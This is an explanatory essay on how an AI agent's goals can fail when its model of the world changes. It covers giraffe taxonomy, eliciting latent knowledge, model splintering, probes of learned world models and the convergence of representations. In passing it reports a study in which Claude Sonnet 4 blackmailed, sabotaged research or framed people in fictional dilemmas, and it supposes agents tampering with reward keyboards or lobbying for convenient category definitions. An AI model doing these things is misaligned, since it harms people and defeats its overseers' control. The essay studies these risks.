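Arbital's other example is the chimpanzee. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Once they learn that minds consist of parts, they have to decide how much to value a creature that has some of those parts. Chimpanzees have smaller frontal cortexes than humans. They can plan and feel empathy but don't use recursive language, in which speakers put phrases inside other phrases. Even if scientists agree on all of this, they haven't settled whether we should care about chimpanzees as we care about people. A programmer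 who redefined "person" as a brain with certain regions and abilities would answer that question, perhaps while trying only to update some old code.

Arbital suggests separating the technical part of the problem from the moral part. A designer could first work out how an agent should redefine carbon in a universe where all carbon was carbon-12. The designer could then try to make the agent apply its goal at least to carbon-12, recognize the doubtful cases, and ask about them.

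### Asking the designers

The obvious way to resolve a doubtful case is to ask the people who set the goal. To limit questions, the agent can ask only when different interpretations would lead to different actions. For example, it should ask before choosing between northern and southern giraffes, but not before stopping poachers who kill both. Arbital prefers asking to having the agent maximize an average over the interpretations, as if it were merely uncertain which one was true.

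But the agent has to know whom to ask. If its goal describes programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and it later believes the world consists only of quantum fields, it may no longer be able to find any programmers. The designer could instead define them as whoever caused the agent's code to exist, whatever they are made of. Arbital credits Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with pointing out a weakness in definitions based on causes. If a distant superintelligence ran many simulations of the agent, and the agent couldn't tell whether it was in one, it might conclude that the superintelligence was the most probable cause of everything it observed. A simpler option is to treat whatever someone types on a particular keyboard as the answer, but the agent could tamper with a keyboard as easily as with a reward button.

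The designers also have to realize that there is something to ask about. A discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* describes a robot surgeon that turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog passes every ordinary health test but starves because its body can't use any food on Earth. An owner who had never heard of left-handed and right-handed molecules would approve the operation, and even an autopsy would show nothing wrong. But a mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original, and moving or rotating a dog is harmless, so the agent can't tell from the geometry which changes it should ask about.

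#### When features come apart

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for cases where the concepts that define a goal stop working in a new model or situation. *Value extrapolation* is the task of extending the goal to fit. In Armstrong's approach, the system looks for several extensions that agree with what it already knows, then asks people to choose or acts cautiously.

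In an everyday example from the same article, the organizers of a paragliding event distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a valid local license. The organizers could adjust their categories in several sensible ways, and they chose one that suited their legal and practical goals.

One reader replied that a system could detect this situation without understanding the organizers' goals. Every pilot in the earlier cases had both a license and experience or had neither, so the system could decline to judge a pilot who had only one. The reader conceded that this requires some assumption about which features matter. If the unlicensed pilots had all been named John, Sarah or Kelly, the system would also need to assume that names were irrelevant.

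Caution means different things for different goals. An agent that has to produce diamonds is cautious if it counts only clear cases, since then nobody can complain about the result. An agent that has to protect species or persons would have to include the doubtful cases, because otherwise it might destroy something valuable. If $T_1, T_2, \dots$ are the sets of things that count under the different interpretations, the agent can use

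$$\text{credit only for } \bigcap_i T_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{no harm to } \bigcup_i T_i.$$

Judging from the examples, the left-hand set contains what counts under every interpretation, and the right-hand set contains what counts under at least one. With enough interpretations, the left-hand set could become empty, and the right-hand set could include so much that the agent could hardly act.

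### Could a program find the right category by itself?

*Implications of automated ontology identification* argues that it may be impossible to teach the agent a concept from clear examples and have it extend the concept safely without asking about each case. The paper responds to a report by the Alignment Research Center on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what an AI system knows but does not reveal. In the report's main example, an AI system controls a vault containing a diamond. A program called the *predictor* forecasts what the cameras will show if the system carries out a plan. A second program, the *reporter*, reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

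People can answer this question reliably for simple plans, which make up the *easy set*. The article defines an automated ontology identifier as a method that takes correct answers for the easy set and produces a reporter with two properties:

- It never answers yes when the true answer is no, though it may answer no when the true answer is yes.
- It answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

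The article argues that a method with both properties would be suspiciously powerful. Any new yes must be correct, so the designers can add that case to the easy set and repeat the process with a new predictor and reporter. If $B_k$ is the set of cases with a yes after round $k$, and $T$ is the set of cases in which the true answer is yes, then

$$B_0 \subset B_1 \subset B_2 \subset \cdots \subseteq T.$$

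If the designers can always find a predictor that does the necessary calculations, they have no reason to stop the process until it answers every case correctly. It would then have extended the concept of a diamond in a vault to situations that nobody had imagined.

The informal part of the argument is that people extend their concepts according to their values, as the paragliding organizers did. A system that extended a concept correctly without limit would therefore need a great deal of information about human values. So would a system that stopped at the right point, because that point is where a person who understood the situation would want to revise the concept. But the designers supplied only answers to factual questions about a vault, so it is unclear where that information could have come from. The article does not include a formal proof of impossibility.

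#### Does one more case lead to every case?

Readers found several gaps in the argument. One objection used the article's other example, a program that decides whether an essay in Hungarian is about astrology. Suppose the easy set contains only essays below a certain length. If an essay is one character too long because of a trailing space, the program can handle it by deleting the space. In the next round it can handle two extra spaces, then three, and so on forever. Every round solves new cases, but the program never learns anything about essays with more words. The reply was that the definition may need to require progress on a certain percentage of the remaining cases.

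A real system would also sometimes give a false yes, which later rounds would treat as a fact. If each new yes had a 0.1 percent chance of being false, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one false yes among the first 1,000.

The reader who raised the astrology example also proposed a more direct argument. Two designers could give the same answers for every easy case but disagree about one difficult case. A system that has seen only the easy cases can't know which designer it is working for, so it can never safely answer yes to the difficult one. The reply was that this would prove too much, since programs learn to tell cats from dogs even though the examples never completely rule out other categories. But those programs aren't guaranteed to avoid every mistake. Carbon-14 is a difficult case of the kind the reader described. If all the diamonds in the examples consist of carbon-12,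 the examples are consistent both with a designer who would accept carbon-14 and with one who wouldn't.

#### Leaving some cases undecided

The most useful objection is that a category need not have a correct answer for every case. If a machine takes a diamond apart molecule by molecule and rebuilds it, there may be no fact about whether the original diamond is still in the vault. A reporter could call such cases ambiguous, but it would still have to recognize easy cases and answer some difficult but clear ones. A planner that accepted only a clear yes could then keep the diamond safe by avoiding strange situations. Similarly, it could make sure that nobody burned in a volcano without having to classify every possible arrangement of molecules as a person or not.

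This answers a large part of the argument, because the process can stop when it has covered the clear cases. But it is hard to know which cases are clear. Most systems and most owners, for example, would see the mirror-image dog as a clear case of a healthy dog.

The objection also assumes that the agent can avoid the ambiguous cases. That is reasonable for a diamond in a vault, but not for giraffes, because they already exist and experts disagree about how to classify them.

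### The case against a fixed category

Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, objects to developers turning a contested idea into a single technical category before any of these procedures begin. He calls this *ontological flattening* if four conditions hold: the idea is contested or depends on context; the system reduces it to a fixed category, measure or rule; disagreement disappears or counts as noise; and the people affected have no real power to challenge the choice.

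His examples are AI systems that judge city streets. In one project, people from 30 community organizations proposed 634 concepts for what makes a public space inclusive, and workshops reduced these to six criteria. Participants then compared pairs of images, and the developers used majority votes to train an image generator. People preferred its images to the original model's more often than the reverse, but many comparisons were neutral. A neutral answer might mean that the images were equally good, that a picture couldn't show what mattered, or that people disagreed. Training on majority votes loses these differences. In another project, 12 people described 100 street scenes in 30 respects, and in some they disagreed more than chance would explain. Scoring a model's accuracy in those respects makes little sense, because there is no stable correct answer to compare it with.

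Consulting more people doesn't necessarily prevent flattening. Mushkani distinguishes between systems that give varied answers and systems whose categories the affected people can change. A model could describe a street from several points of view and still treat accessibility as something visible in a photograph. His evidence is limited because all three of his cases come from projects he took part in. He also proposes a way to audit AI systems for these problems, but acknowledges that he has no evidence yet that it improves outcomes.

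Taken to an extreme, the objection would make it impossible to check an agent's behavior. A program can verify that, according to a given model, none of the populations on a list falls below its present size, but it can't verify that a plan protects whatever people might come to value about giraffes. A vague goal also gives the agent more room to choose a convenient interpretation. Mushkani accepts that AI systems need fixed categories. He considers a category legitimate if its scope is limited, its developers explain their reasons and record the alternatives and the dissent, and the people affected can appeal or have it revised. A designer can therefore check today's plans against a fixed definition and still change it later.

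By these standards, the giraffe decisions look fairly good. IUCN's specialists published their reasoning and intend to revise the classification as new evidence appears. The US agency asked the public whether it should list giraffes as species or as subspecies, but told people that comments merely supporting or opposing the proposal would not count as substantial information. Mushkani would classify this as consultation, which lets people speak but gives them no power over the result.

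Careful wording can also reduce how much a specification depends on the disputed category. Requiring an agent to keep every population on a detailed list alive also protects every species that biologists could form by grouping those populations. The designer doesn't have to decide whether there are one, four or seven species of giraffe. This approach fails if a later classification divides one of the populations, or if the agent can't save them all and has to choose.

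Allowing revisions creates a risk that the agent may influence them. If its goal were to reduce the number of threatened species, it could argue for merging the northern giraffe with the southern one, which would remove a species from the list without saving any animals. The decision should therefore belong to people who gain nothing from an easier definition. They would still have to rely on the agent for much of their evidence, since it might be the first to discover that a category no longer fits the world.

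## Do trained AI systems hold one model of the world, and do their values carry over?

To judge whether an AI system's categories still fit the world, people need to know which categories it uses. Developers don't write a large neural network's ontology by hand, so they have to discover it by experiment. The easiest place to start is a subject that scientists already model well, such as the motion of planets.

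### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network trained to predict orbits learns anything like Newton's model. The network was a transformer, the kind behind most language models. It was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the next positions of the sun and planets from their earlier positions, recorded at regular intervals. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation. This accuracy doesn't show that the network learned Newton's model, because Kepler could also predict orbits, by describing them as ellipses, before Newton explained them with a law of gravity that solves many other problems too.

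They tested this by *fine-tuning* the network (training it further on a small amount of new data) and looking at how it extrapolated. In Newton's mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that relied on this state should make similar predictions for two orbits whose states are nearly the same. After fine-tuning on 100 small datasets, the network often made different predictions for orbits in very similar states, and similar predictions for orbits in very different ones.

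Next, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet. They applied symbolic regression to five random samples of its predictions. Symbolic regression is a computer search for a short formula that fits data. The correct formula is $m_1 m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them.

| Sample | Force is proportional to | Variables in the formula |
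|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ | $r$, $m_2$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ | $m_1$ |
| 3 | $\cos\left(\sin\left(\frac{0.48}{m_1}\right)\right)$ | $m_1$ |
| 4 | $\sin\left(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\right)$ | $r$, $m_1$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ | $m_2$ |

None of the formulas contains all three variables. Doubling the distance should cut the force to a quarter, but under the formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 the force would not change. The search itself works, because it found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple program with access to the true state.

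Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all the samples come from one fine-tuned network, so there may instead be no short formula that describes its predictions, and the search may have settled on a different poor fit each time. In either case, a goal about gravity would have nothing definite to refer to in this network.

The researchers found similar gaps in simpler worlds, including a line of up to five positions, much like de Blanc's corridor. Transformers trained on walks along this line always predicted legal moves. But with five positions, they scored only 0.48 for treating different routes to the same position alike, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78.

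The other was the board game Othello. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right. It had apparently learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move. A goal that depended on the position of every disc would therefore rely on distinctions that such a network tends to ignore.

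They also ran a small test on three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the strength at the rest. Most of the results were poor, although these models had certainly read about Newton's law. The prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, so the test measured whether a model would recognize that the law applied, which is harder than applying it on request. More capable models have since replaced all three.

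### Kepler's model or Newton's?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own symbol with a random starting representation, so before training, neighboring bins had no more similar representations than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned which bins were close together. Its internal representation turned a circular orbit into four fuzzy clouds, and a network that can't represent distances accurately can hardly calculate a force from them.

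Continuous coordinates avoid this problem, but small errors then accumulate until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training. Their network then predicted orbits well but still did not use Newton's model.

The number of past positions available to the network determined the outcome. In Newton's mechanics, the two most recent positions are enough to predict the next one if they are close together in time. The researchers trained networks with different limits on this number and used *linear probes*, which check whether a weighted sum of a network's internal values reproduces a given quantity. The table shows the share of the variation that the probes accounted for.

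| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given 100 positions, the network apparently fits an ellipse to the whole path and continues the curve, as Kepler might have done, but given only two, it calculates a force. The same architecture can therefore learn either of two models of the same planets, depending on a setting that a developer might choose for convenience. The Keplerian network also made better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose it, even though it represents forces less precisely.

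This reply doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. They had already objected that several quantities may be readable from a network at once, and a probe can't show which of them the network uses. Both rows of the table show this problem, since even the less well represented quantities score about 0.9. Liu and colleagues also used a simpler dataset, in which every planet orbits a sun of the same mass, so their network never had to learn how the force depends on the sun's mass.

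### Success with an inaccurate model

An agent that acts in the world might need a better model of it than a system that only predicts. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested this with three systems, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, that each learn an internal model of an environment and how actions change it. The tasks were simple ones with known physics, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

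Their standard resembles the test for causal abstraction, in which intervening and translating must give the same result in either order. Let $f$ be the true effect of an action $a$ on the state $s$, let $r$ be the agent's encoding of a state, and let $\hat f$ be its internal prediction. The model is faithful only if

$$\hat f\big(r(s),a\big) = r\big(f(s,a)\big),$$

so that predicting from the encoded state matches encoding the state that actually follows. The encoding must also preserve everything about the state.

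None of the three systems solved the tasks by modeling the environment accurately. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards even when their predictions went wrong within a few steps, especially when they learned from images, which don't directly show velocity. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, reward was uncorrelated with prediction accuracy.

To find out how TD-MPC2 did this, the researchers removed the parts that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with its internal model alone. The agent did as well as before where the model was accurate, but much worse in the two image-based tasks where the model was inaccurate, because the removed parts had been compensating for its errors.

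A designer might attach a goal to the component labeled "world model" and find that the agent's behavior depends mostly on something else. The proof that sufficiently general agents need world models doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't establish which part of an agent contains the model.

### Do different networks converge?

There is also evidence that networks become more alike as they improve. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *platonic representation hypothesis*. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains it, larger and better networks converge toward one representation of the world's statistical structure, even if some learn from images and others from text. If this is right, a designer could hope to find the same concepts in every good network.

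The usual evidence comes from comparing which items different networks represent as similar. Suppose researchers have 1,000 pictures with captions. For each picture, they find the 10 other pictures that an image network represents most similarly, and the 10 other captions that a language network represents most similarly to that picture's caption. If three of those captions belong to pictures on the first list, the overlap is 30 percent, while chance alone would give about 1 percent. The overlap tends to be higher for more capable networks.

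Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, questioned how much of the trend is real. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so larger networks are more likely to get a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data to measure what scores chance alone would produce.

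After the correction, measures of overall similarity no longer rose much with network size, but the overlap between neighbors still did. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that networks increasingly agreed about which items are neighbors without agreeing about how far apart they are.

The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best score taken over many layers can itself make the overall trend disappear. They consider it an open question whether networks converge on a whole representation, and they class neighbor overlap as one of the weaker criteria for such convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus about what the networks are converging to. Most of this work compares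 networks that process fixed images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored in models that predict the effects of actions.

Even perfect agreement about neighbors would be much weaker than agreement about what exists. A biologist who recognizes one species of giraffe and another who recognizes four would both place a Masai giraffe closer to a northern giraffe than to a zebra. Their lists of neighbors could match completely even though they disagree about the number of species. Neighbor overlap also doesn't test the two conditions for a natural latent, so it can't show that one network's concept is a function of another's. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more broadly that similar patterns may reflect spurious correlations, and recommends studying how a system uses its representations in particular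 tasks. The experiments on planets come closer to doing this than a comparison of neighbors does.

### Asking a language model about conflicting theories

A language model can also answer questions about scientific pluralism directly. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) starts from a survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements from 0 to 100. One statement was that having conflicting theories about the same phenomena is valuable for physics, and another was that if a classical and a quantum model both explain a phenomenon, neither is closer to the truth.

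The researchers instructed GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, to impersonate each participant. The prompt gave each physicist's field and experience, or each philosopher's position in the debate about realism. The average ratings differed from the human ones by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. The simulated participants leaned slightly less toward scientific realism than the human ones and contradicted themselves less often.

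The simulated answers were also much less varied. Real physicists' ratings of the value of conflicting theories clustered toward one end of the scale with a long tail, while the simulated ratings formed a symmetrical hump. An agent that consulted simulated experts about a disputed category would probably underestimate how much real experts disagree.

The study asked an old model to play physicists and predict their answers, so it doesn't measure the model's own view of pluralism. Even a stated view would be poor evidence of how a system combines theories. The language models in the force experiment, for example, could presumably have recited Newton's law, but they didn't use it on numerical problems that required it.

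### Do trained values carry over?

Developers train current language models to behave well using examples and written principles, without defining a utility function over a model of physics. Whether the resulting values extend to new circumstances is therefore an empirical question. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, tested this with fictional dilemmas in which the AI could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training.

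| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last kind of training is the least like the tests, because the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. It worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas, and it produced the best results on a separate, broader audit. Training on situations like the test reduced misbehavior in the test but didn't improve results on the separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations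 far more often than later models.

The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of misbehavior rose to 19 percent. Training on reasons seems to help a system handle cases that its examples don't cover. This is encouraging for anyone who worries about a goal that contains a definition but not the reasons for it, as with carbon-14 diamonds.

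Those reasons can also lead to different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave them identical examples of good behavior. The models could still end up with different values because the examples alone did not determine which values to learn. Two designers can similarly agree about every easy case and disagree about a hard one.

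Developers want to know in advance which values a model will learn. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, to anticipate how training will shape its models' alignment. He also warns that reading a model's written reasoning may reveal fewer problems in future, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. If a model began to apply a valued category differently, its written reasoning might not show the change.

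#### A new situation or a new ontology?

These experiments change the situation but not the ontology. An AI that learns from advice about a copyright dispute, and then has a chance to blackmail someone, can use the same concepts of a person, a threat and a lie in both cases. The test doesn't require it to replace those concepts or use two incompatible versions of them. Good results therefore show that values can extend to unfamiliar events, but they are only indirect evidence about what would happen to a goal in an ontological crisis.

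A direct test could begin with the two networks that Liu and colleagues trained. Researchers could teach the Keplerian network to choose maneuvers that put a spacecraft into a larger orbit. They could then restrict it to two past positions and keep training it until it represented forces precisely, with no further training on which orbits to prefer. A second network would need the same amount of extra training with its original 100 positions. Otherwise, ordinary forgetting could explain a lost preference.

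In this case, a correct translation exists. In the units of their dataset, the size of an orbit (half the length of the ellipse) is

$$a = \frac{1}{2/r - v^2},$$

where $r$ is the distance from the sun and $v$ is the speed. At a distance of 1, a speed of 1 gives an orbit of size 1, and a speed of 1.2 gives one of about 1.8. The two most recent positions are enough to estimate both $r$ and $v$, so the goal still makes sense in Newton's model. The experiment would show whether the network's preference followed this translation or attached itself to something easier to compute, such as the present distance from the sun.

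To test a goal across models that stay in use together, researchers would need to keep both networks and let the agent consult either one. The networks' forecasts would diverge over long periods, so some maneuvers would look better in one model than in the other. Researchers could then check whether the agent chose the more accurate network for each forecast or the one that predicted the larger orbit.
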